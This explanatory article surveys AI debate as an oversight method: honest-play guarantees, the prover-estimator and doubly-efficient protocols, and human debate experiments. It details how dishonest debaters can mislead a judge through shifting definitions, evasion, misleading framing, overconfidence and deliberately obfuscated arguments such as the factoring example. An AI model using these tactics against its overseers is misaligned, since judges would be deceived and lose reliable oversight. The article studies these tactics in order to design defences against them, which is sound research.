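# Whether honest debaters can be forced into arbitrarily bad positions in debate protocols

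## The debate game and three ways an honest debater's position can be bad

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, usually a human, who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the system that wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and based it on the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, this training will teach systems to tell the truth, but it teaches dishonesty if a dishonest opponent can force an honest debater into a losing position. Much of the theoretical work since then is about how bad that position can get and which rules limit it.

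### Why a debate, and how one runs

Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. For some tasks a program supplies it by comparing a number, checking a formal proof or running tests. For many others a person has to assess the output, and may not be able to do so reliably. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions that the instructions don't cover. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one, and an expert reading the finished paper could easily miss this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the difficulty to grow as systems pass human ability, because people may then be unable to judge even a system's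 justification for its work.

Code review shows how a debate gets around this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system, Alice, submits a large pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) and another, Bob, looks for faults in it. Bob says that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function on that input and defends her result. Bob then disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library it calls does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the documentation, and Bob answers that the production system runs a different version. A human can now look up the version number and decide who is right without understanding the pull request.

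A debate protocol specifies who may say what, in which order, and how the judge assigns rewards. In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains whatever the other loses. In most later protocols the debaters have fixed roles, where Alice proposes and defends an answer and Bob challenges it.

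The code review is also an example of recursive debate, in which a debater splits a claim into sub-claims, one of the players or a rule selects one of them, and the debate continues on that one. If every claim rests on ten sub-claims and the argument runs five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge examines only one. The outcome therefore depends on which branch the debate follows. Irving and colleagues proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can always steer the debate to the right branch for problems in PSPACE, a very large class. Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes most of the trouble for honest ones.

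### Which honest player a guarantee protects

An honest debater follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes and states only what it believes to be true. Most theorems also assume that these beliefs are correct. An honest debater may be defending a correct answer or attacking a wrong one, and each role has its own guarantee.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the clearest definitions, which cover questions with a yes-or-no answer. A protocol specifies an honest strategy A for arguing "yes", an honest strategy B for arguing "no", and a verifier that carries out the judge's part. The definitions use two probabilities, c above one half and s below it.

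- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, the verifier accepts with probability at least c when A plays against any opponent whatever.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, the verifier accepts with probability at most s when B plays against any opponent whatever.

"Any opponent" includes one with unlimited computing time, while A and B must work within a stated time limit. In the code review, completeness protects Alice when her code works and Bob raises false complaints. Soundness protects Bob when the code has a bug and Alice defends it anyway; he then wins with probability at least 1 − s. If a fixed gap separates c from s, repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict lowers both error rates.

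A judge who rejects good code because the protocol lacks completeness makes the method useless, but accepting bad code because it lacks soundness is dangerous. A designer who cannot have both properties will usually give up some completeness. The prover-estimator protocol does this explicitly by rejecting even a correct argument if small errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. It therefore does not guarantee a win for an honest Alice whose only argument for a true answer is fragile.

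### Payoff, workload and running score

"Arbitrarily bad" can mean at least three things for an honest debater. The division below is only a way to organise the results, and no paper on debate uses it.

In the simplest sense, an honest debater's position is bad when their chance of winning, or their expected reward, falls towards the lowest value the rules allow. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model simple enough to show this exactly. The world is a list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater makes N arguments. Suppose the question is whether K particular features all equal 1. They do, but the judge starts by giving each of them even odds. The honest debater answers 1, and the opponent answers 0 and spends every turn on irrelevant features. If N is smaller than K, the honest debater can reveal only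 N of the K features, so the judge ends up assigning the true answer a probability of 2^−(K−N).

Each debater's payoff in the model depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is. With K features and N turns, the honest debater's payoff is 2 × 2^−(K−N) − 1. With ten turns and ten features, the honest debater reveals everything and gets the maximum payoff of 1. With eleven features the payoff is 0, and with twenty it is about −0.998, where −1 is the worst possible. A shortage of turns is enough to cause this even if nobody lies about any feature, because the honest debater needs many arguments to prove the true answer, while the opponent can obstruct it without making any.

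A debater's position may also be bad in the workload sense, where the debater has a winning strategy but carrying it out takes far too much work. This workload should be compared with the opponent's, since hard questions take effort for everyone. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, warn that in earlier recursive protocols an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than a dishonest one. The cause is the obfuscated argument, which both debaters know has a flaw but neither can locate it with feasible effort. Their example is a pull request that puts all the logic into one giant function. It is surely full of bugs, but probably not even its author could say where they are.

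The honest debater's workload can also be measured in turns. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, a single argument by the dishonest side makes the true answer look impossible, and the honest side must spend k turns explaining it away. Barnes and Christiano describe a cruder version in *Debate update*, a report on debates between human players. When the rules let each side choose the next branch half of the time, a dishonest debater could use its turns to return to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. To discourage this, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice of branch. The same deduction applies to an honest debater who needs to steer through many levels.

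In the third meaning, the running score or an earlier commitment leaves an honest debater no way to recover. If each of six rounds is worth one point and the debater has lost the first five, it can't catch up in the last. Recovery is possible if the stakes grow quickly enough. If successive rounds are worth 1, 3, 9 and 27 points, a debater who has lost the first three stands at −13 but can still finish at +14 by winning the fourth. Prover-estimator debate relies on rewards that grow this way.

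Commitments bind debaters similarly. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate about the best holiday destination, in which Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule mostly hurts liars. In an experiment where two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier acting as judge, the honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could adapt its story and 88.9% when the liar had to name a digit in advance. But the rule also holds an honest debater to a poor opening argument.

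### The floor under honest play

All three meanings fit into one formula. Fix the honest strategy σ, let τ stand for any strategy of the opponent, and write u for the honest debater's payoff. The payoff floor is

F(σ) = min over τ of E[u(σ, τ)],

where E is the average over the random choices made during play. The floor is what the honest debater can count on against the most damaging opponent. The payoff question is whether F is positive and what it depends on. For workload, one asks whether F stays positive when σ may use only modestly more computation than τ. For the running score, one computes the same minimum from a position partway through the debate, where a position consists of the claims made, the score so far and the claim now in dispute.

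In two protocols, an honest debater's guaranteed minimum depends on the problem. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a suitable argument has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the depth of the recursion and ρ measures how strongly errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob facing a wrong answer wins with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the prover's minimum is 1/4,096 and Bob's is 1/1,024. No opponent can push an honest debater below these minimums on that problem, but they shrink towards zero as debates get deeper, so neither protocol has a single positive minimum that covers every problem. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, makes Bob very likely to catch the lie,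 but it adds a lot of work.

Guaranteeing the honest debater a positive minimum payoff is also not enough to ensure that training encourages honesty. The incentive to be honest is the difference between what honesty secures and what lying earns. If a liar can earn as much as the guaranteed minimum, the guarantee gives it no reason to become honest.

The floor also applies only if the debater has followed the strategy from the beginning. If an honest debater takes over Alice's side after someone else has made a false sub-claim, the debate in Li and colleagues' protocol may already be heading for a leaf where the judge's answer contradicts hers, and no theorem guarantees that she can recover. A debater that sincerely believes something false puts itself in the same kind of position.

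An honest debater can also end up in a lost position. Suppose Alice's code has a bug in one component and Bob, following the rules, randomly selects a sound one. Alice can then win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate. Bob's floor still holds because it is an average over his random choice, and he had a fair chance of selecting the faulty component. Among Barnes and Christiano's human players, the honest side could get into trouble through its own choices. One honest debater, arguing about melting icebergs, expected to lose if the judge examined a particular step of the argument, and wanted to go back and rebuild that part.

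### Who must move first, and on which questions

Theorems about debate also differ in the kind of equilibrium they establish. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds as well as possible. Suppose Alice can submit sound code or hide a bug in one of two components, and Bob has time to check only one component. The table gives invented payoffs for Alice; Bob's are the negatives of hers.

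| Alice's choice | Bob checks the parser | Bob checks the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bug in the parser | −1 | 1 |
| Bug in the cache | 1 | −1 |

Honesty is not dominant here, because if Bob always checks the cache, a bug in the parser earns Alice more than sound code does. If she has to commit first and Bob responds, either bug earns her −1, so sound code is her best choice. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. Raising the top row to 1 makes honesty dominant, because no lie can then do better.

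Bob could also toss a coin, which holds either bug to an average of 0 even if he knows nothing about Alice's plan. When there are countless possible lies and his computing power is limited, he may have no strategy that works whatever Alice does. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 proof, Bob's strategy comes from playing Alice repeatedly against herself, so it exists only once Alice's strategy is fixed. The honest prover has a single strategy that works against every estimator, but the estimator may need a different strategy for each dishonest prover. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to find his response.

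Li and colleagues restore the coin toss by having Bob choose a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he computes from the structure of Alice's argument alone. They describe honesty as dominant for both players. That is exactly right for an Alice with a suitable argument, because she always wins. It is true for Bob in a looser sense, because a reviewer who happened to know where the bug was would do better than random selection in any single debate, and this advantage becomes negligible only after many repetitions.

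Finally, guarantees differ in the questions they cover. The floor assumes the worst opponent, but in this literature a worst-case guarantee is one that holds on every individual question, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a reviewer who breaks even on 990 pull requests and scores −1 on another ten averages −0.01, and nobody could tell from that average that the reviewer's position on those ten was as bad as possible. Soundness in prover-estimator debate is average-case, while Li and colleagues prove theirs for every question. An average-case guarantee can be enough for training, which responds to expected reward, and Buhl and colleagues build their safety argument for settings where a few mistakes do little damage. An average-case guarantee is not enough for someone who has to rely on the verdict about one particular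 pull request.

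## Honest play with unlimited computation or a fully written-out argument

Irving and colleagues proved the oldest guarantee for debate in 2018. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the honest side is certain to win on every individual question. A 2023 protocol protects honest debaters with limited computing power, but they have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check.

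### A debate as a game on a formula

The judge in the 2018 theorem is a computer program that stands in for the human. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If a single debater shows the judge a proposed solution, the judge can answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two opposing debaters and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

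The proof uses quantified formulas. These are logical statements about variables that can be 0 or 1, where each variable comes with either "there is" or "for all". Every PSPACE problem translates into a formula of this kind, and the translation takes only polynomial time. A very small formula shows how the debate works:

there is an x such that, for all y: (x or y) and (x or not y).

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice picks values for the "there is" variables and Bob for the "for all" variables, in the order the variables appear. The judge then puts in the values and checks the result.

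After each move, a shorter formula remains, and it is either true or false. Suppose it is true. If Alice moves next, "there is" means that at least one value leaves a true formula, so she picks that one. If Bob moves next, "for all" means that both values leave a true formula, so he can't make it false. The formula is therefore still true when the variables run out, and Alice wins. If the original formula is false, Bob wins in the same way, because no value Alice picks makes it true and he always has a value that keeps it false. A property that still holds after every move in this way is called an invariant.

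The example has only four possible games:

| Alice picks x | Bob picks y | x or y | x or not y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | true | true | Alice |
| 0 | 0 | false | true | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | Bob |

The formula is true, and Alice wins by picking 1. Suppose she carelessly picks 0, and a perfectly honest and capable debater then takes over her side. The original formula is still true, but the new debater must defend "for all y: y and not y", which is false, so it has already lost. Like the payoff floor, the theorem covers only positions an honest debater has reached by its own honest play.

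To choose a value that keeps the formula true, Alice must work out whether the shorter formula is true. With 100 variables, trying every combination takes about 10³⁰ evaluations. A computer that does a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy and don't expect machine learning systems to solve all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that a designer who assumes unlimited computing power could end up with a protocol in which an honest language model wins only by searching through every possible solution.

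### Narrowing a long computation to one step

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about long computations. Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps, and Alice states what its memory contains at the end and at step 512. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the contents at the middle of that half, and they repeat this. After ten rounds, a single step remains, and the judge can carry it out and compare the result with Alice's claim.

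If Alice is lying, Bob can win by running the program once and recording each state. He picks the first half when Alice's middle state differs from his record and the second half when it matches. The disputed stretch then always starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one, so it contains an error. Suppose Alice's first wrong state is at step 700. Her states at steps 512, 640, 672, 688, 696, 698 and 699 match Bob's record, while those at 768, 704 and 700 don't, so the debate narrows to the step from 699 to 700.

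A dishonest Alice gains nothing by inventing states as she goes instead of sticking to one account. If her middle state is correct, the second half contains an error, and if it is incorrect, the first half does. An honest Alice reports the true states from her own run, so it doesn't matter which half Bob picks.

The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the computation, so even 2¹⁰⁰ steps need only 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check how many primes there are below a huge number. Alice states a count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this until the judge has a single number to test. This saves the judge a great deal of work, but an honest Bob still needs the true counts, and for a large enough range no real system could compute them.

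Computer scientists had already used this kind of search for outsourced computing. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers. The client is sure to learn the right answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the job. The client compares short fingerprints of the servers' memory instead of reading its contents. These fingerprints are produced by a hash function, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of their protocols is now used commercially to give competing, self-interested parties a reason to tell the truth.

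Later work on these systems found two problems that also matter for debate. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which describes a system called TrueBit, rejects the assumption that at least one party is honest, because everyone may be acting out of self-interest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) deals with disputes among many parties and finds that a simple tournament fails because parties can lie during the search. A side that gives a false answer partway through can lose a dispute it would otherwise have won, much as Alice did by picking x = 0. To prevent this, each side commits in advance to a tree of fingerprints with one entry for every step, and the referee can check each answer against it. For long computations, storing that many entries can become impractical.

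### A full transcript and one disputed step

AI systems often do work that depends on human judgement, such as drafting a law or a contract. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. They assume that the debaters have learned to predict its answers accurately. The judge has to ask a person, so only the judge's questions take up human time. Only the dishonest debater has unlimited time, as in their definitions of completeness and soundness.

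Human judgement is also the reason for having two debaters. For purely mathematical problems, the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that this result fails when the computation consults a black box, whereas the corresponding result for debate still holds. If an outcome depends on every one of a million human answers, a single prover can falsify one of them, and the judge would have to check them all to find it. In a debate, the opponent can point to the false answer. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough in special cases, such as when a small share of wrong answers can never change the result, because the judge can then rely on random spot checks.

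Suppose that people's answers never vary, and that a program solves the problem in T steps, some of which are questions to a human. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out a transcript of the whole run, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

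If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice writes the real transcript, and every step Bob could name will pass. If the true answer is no, Alice has to present a transcript that ends in yes. However much computing power she has, at least one of its steps must be wrong, because a transcript with no wrong steps would be the real one and would end in no. An honest Bob runs the program himself, compares his transcript with hers and names the first step that doesn't follow.

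The honest debater therefore wins every time, in running time O(T log T). For a million steps, log T is about 20, so honest debating takes roughly twenty times as much computation as solving the problem, up to a constant factor. The number of human judgements is O(1), so it doesn't grow with T.

The judge doesn't have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits the judge must read when the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates and Alice writes down the value of every gate. The judge reads the gate location Bob gives, that gate's value and the values of its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. They also proved that a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, although the debaters in that result again have unlimited computing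 power.

Each debater makes only one move in the transcript protocol, so an opponent has little opportunity to manoeuvre an honest debater into trouble.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Unequal ability matters less here than they suggest, because an honest debater only needs to be able to run the program and predict human answers, even against a far stronger opponent. Their objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because the theorem shows that an honest debater would win but doesn't ensure that either debater is honest.

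### When human answers vary

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model a human answer as a random draw, as if the judge asked a person picked at random. This lets a dishonest Alice choose an outcome for each step that is believable by itself, even though the whole sequence is about as likely as fifty heads in a row. Bob then cannot point to any single step as wrong. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and left it open.

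The 2023 protocol takes the choice of outcomes away from Alice. At each step she states the probability that the answer is yes. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. If either debater picks at random, the result is random too, so neither can steer it alone. The protocol records a yes if the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability. Alice can now lie only about the probabilities, and Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks she has. The judge then puts that step's question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides the outcome.

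Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves out one study and estimates that a person would see such a flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob objects, so human raters are asked whether they see one. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them do, and otherwise Bob wins.

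In this version the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. It can't be certain of winning because the theorem assumes only that the program gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, and errors in estimating the probabilities lower its chance slightly further. Over 101 repetitions, a debater who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins a majority about 98% of the time.

The theorem also requires that the result not be too sensitive to the human answers. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than K times δ, where K is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting the average of many answers with whether the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people are certain to say no, and then each becomes 0.1% likely to say yes. The expected share of yes answers rises by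 0.001, but the chance of an odd number rises from 0 to about 0.43. Errors too small for anyone to detect could therefore make a debate about the odd-or-even question go wrong.

The number of human judgements grows with K² but still doesn't depend on T. Even for K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements if Bob stops the debate, because the judge must detect an error as small as 1/600 in Alice's figure. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified with the proof checker Lean uses different constants. The current result shows how the number of judgements grows, but it isn't a practical procedure for collecting them.

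### What writing everything out costs

Doubly-efficient debate works only if a person with enough time could check the argument from beginning to end and Alice can write it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to problems where Alice must also come up with the solution. In the caffeine example, she would write the research plan herself and justify each part. The time limit in this extension assumes that she already has the solution, so the guarantee doesn't cover an honest Alice who can't find one.

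*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up essay to the doubly-efficient paper, considers how long the written argument might be. It could be impractically long even if putting an AI system's reasoning into steps humans can check lengthens it only polynomially, as one might expect because human judgement and AI reasoning are both forms of computation. If n steps became n³, an argument of 10,000 steps would grow to a trillion. A language model might also have learned a quick way to solve a problem from its training data, while a justification that people could check would be about as long as that data.

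The essay therefore adds a second oracle, which stands for the debaters' trained intuition and can answer questions that people can't. Anyone can expand each of its answers into steps that people can check, though this takes extra work. This suggests a recursive debate in which Alice writes a short argument that relies on these answers, Bob disputes one of them, and Alice expands only that one. If the argument uses 1,000 answers and each expands into 1,000 steps, the full version has a million steps, but Alice writes only about 2,000.

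This saving depends on Bob knowing which answer to dispute. In the transcript protocol he can always find out by running the program. Here Alice can state answers that neither debater can work out, so Bob faces an obfuscated argument and has to check everything.

As a possible remedy, the essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer questions of that kind. He writes a similar question whose answer he already knows and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy can't answer, Alice's claim to have answered a thousand such questions becomes doubtful. Bob can easily make some kinds of puzzle by choosing the answer first and computing the puzzle from it, but for others, including the proof-of-work puzzles used in cryptography, it is hard to produce even one suitable puzzle together with its answer. Bob's question must also look just like the real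 ones, or the copy could recognise the test and respond differently. In a discussion below the essay, one of its writers concedes that they don't know how to define "similar" precisely enough to make the method work. Prover-estimator debate, published the following year, instead has Bob assign probabilities to Alice's sub-claims.

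## How ambiguity and hidden flaws put honest debaters at a disadvantage

The theorems of 2018 and 2023 deal with precisely stated problems, but people argue in ordinary language. The first evidence on how honest debaters fare in ordinary-language debates comes from experiments with human players in 2019 and 2020, which began at OpenAI. Honest players ran into several difficulties, and the researchers found promising rules to address most of them, but none to address arguments whose flaws neither player could find.

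### Physics questions before a lay judge

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from late 2019 that used human experts, mostly team members and contractors, as stand-ins for capable AI systems. One expert honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

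The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because honesty is supposed to have a systematic advantage in debate, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that. Their first debates, in which players exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters and online workers rushed through the judging, fell well short of the target. The results were still unreliable after the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

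Much of the trouble came from dishonest players evading questions. One player asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice froze unevenly. The dishonest opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer, so an honest player could find the flaw in an argument but still fail to keep the debate on it.

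The team responded with a form of recursive debate. In each round, both players write two to four claims at the same time and then object to each other's claims. A player can concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest player choose which objection to pursue.

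They also left out questions whose answers the honest player knew only from observation. They had tried one about the odd behaviour of slinkies (toy springs), which videos show clearly, but none of them could find a convincing explanation. The experiments therefore tested the easier case, in which honest players could explain their answers.

### Shifting definitions and cross-examination

The new format limited each argument to 250 characters, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. A dishonest debater could use a vague term and choose its meaning after seeing the opponent's objection.

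Barnes and colleagues saw a dishonest player exploit ambiguity in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest player said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but no water spills because the displacement of the ice and air together stays the same. The dishonest player could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest player denied that displacement increased, and the ice and air together if the honest player denied that water would spill. Pointing out this switch took more space than the honest player had, and it didn't reliably convince judges. Judges couldn't just penalise vague statements, because honest players make them too.

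Cross-examination is a rule meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. Once the copy has said whether "between" includes 5, the honest debater knows whether to attack the addition or the count. If the copy answers differently on different occasions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

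If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The practical evidence is weaker, since the researchers found the rule promising in several examples, which is much less convincing than a measured win rate.

Human players can't be copied, so the team designed two substitutes for copying. In the first, a player who gets an unexpected answer can restart the debate from the point where the disputed term first came up. This requires good faith, since a losing player could keep going back. In the second, each player has a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to guess which answer came from Bob's partner,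 and a correct guess wins the debate.

A commenter asked whether honest debaters could have similar problems, for instance when a correct argument uses one term in two senses, but thought this unlikely because the context would make each sense clear. Other comments pointed out weaknesses in the version with partners. If Bob is honest and both answers are the same, Alice's partner still has an even chance of guessing correctly. A dishonest Alice who expects to lose nine out of ten debates could therefore win half of them by challenging Bob.

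Another commenter suggested a simpler rule, under which Bob loses if he and his partner give different answers to a yes-or-no question, but noted that Alice could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. Someone replied that the guessing partner was there to disregard harmless differences, such as "dog" and "canine". That helps when honest teammates word the same answer differently, but not when they disagree about the answer.

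AI debaters can be copied exactly, but their answers may still vary. The 2019 rules let a debater ask its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest debater misstates its meaning 5% of the time, the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer in ten tries. Because the judge is told to rule against anyone caught misleading, an honest debater needs to be very consistent as well as truthful.

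### Misleading frames, loaded questions and overconfidence

A dishonest player can also mislead without making any false claims. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because 90 of the 100 patients who took it recovered and none had side effects. Both statements are true, but 95 of 100 patients recover without the drug. If Bob has to dispute one of these two statements, he has no false one to choose.

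Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. Bob can direct the debate to that question and explain there what Alice left out. Having both players write their opening arguments at the same time also helps, because honest players in the earlier debates did worse when they could only attack a framework their opponent had set up.

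That question uses the word "better" because asking whether a statement is true can put an honest debater in an awkward position. For example, calling "The King of France is bald" either true or false sounds wrong, because France has no king. The later rules therefore have the judge compare two answers to a question, so an honest debater can reply that there is no such king.

Honest debaters can also lose by stating their uncertainty accurately. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule that compares the logarithms of the two probabilities. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, an average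 loss of about 0.09. The dishonest debater still comes out ahead in most debates, so the rule favors honesty only if debaters aim for the highest expected score.

Debaters may also give conditional probabilities. Suppose a dishonest argument needs both A and B to be true, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. With conditional probabilities, the honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

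### Errors that neither debater can find

Being able to say that one of several claims is false doesn't help an honest debater much if the debate has to continue on only one of them. Barnes had this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it must if there is no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster), which seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

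A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, but debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest player could often deliberately construct obfuscated arguments like this one.

Their simplest illustration uses factoring. A computer can quickly show that a large number is composite (not prime) without finding any of its factors. For any prime x above 2, dividing 2^(x−1) by x leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable refinement of this check, in their version of the example. Finding the factors is much harder, and they note that no efficient method is known.

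In one example, Alice claims that x = 524,288,572,861 is prime. The number is 524,287 times 1,000,003, and a computer can factor it at once, but here it stands in for a much larger number that neither debater can factor. Both debaters know from a quick primality test that x is composite. Alice divides the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 into ten equal intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x other than 1. If all ten claims were true, her argument would be valid, because any composite number of this size has such a factor below a million.

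Bob knows that one claim is false but not which one, so he picks an interval at random. Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue for six rounds, until a single number is left and the judge can test it by division. Bob wins only if he picks the right interval every time:

| Round | Interval that contains the factor | Chance that Bob is still on the right path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,001 to 600,000 | 1 in 10 |
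| 2 | 520,001 to 530,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 524,001 to 525,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 524,201 to 524,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 524,281 to 524,290 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 524,287 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

After one wrong choice, every claim Alice still has to defend is true. She makes only 60 claims in the debate, while Bob might have to test nearly a million numbers to be sure of finding the false one. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, his expected payoff is about −0.999998. Adding rounds brings it as close to −1 as Alice likes. Barnes and Christiano's own example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Reaching a single number in that example would take about 300 rounds with ten intervals each. Cross-examination doesn't help Bob, because Alice's claims are clear and consistent.

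Barnes and Christiano also describe a method that works for any false claim F in formal logic. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong because F is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, and telling which requires knowing whether A is true. She can split each assertion again in the same way. After twenty levels there are about a million statements, and only one is false.

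In the physics debates, dishonest players used a looser form of this method. They chose sub-claims that sounded relevant, would probably be true if their answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many such steps, a player is either defending a true claim or has gathered enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

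### Why a cautious judge also rejects honest arguments

A judge could refuse to accept any argument that might be obfuscated. Alice would then lose her false case about x, but she would also lose many true ones. Suppose she has a correct argument with a million steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob can say that it contains a mistake he can't locate, the same claim an honest Bob made about the factors.

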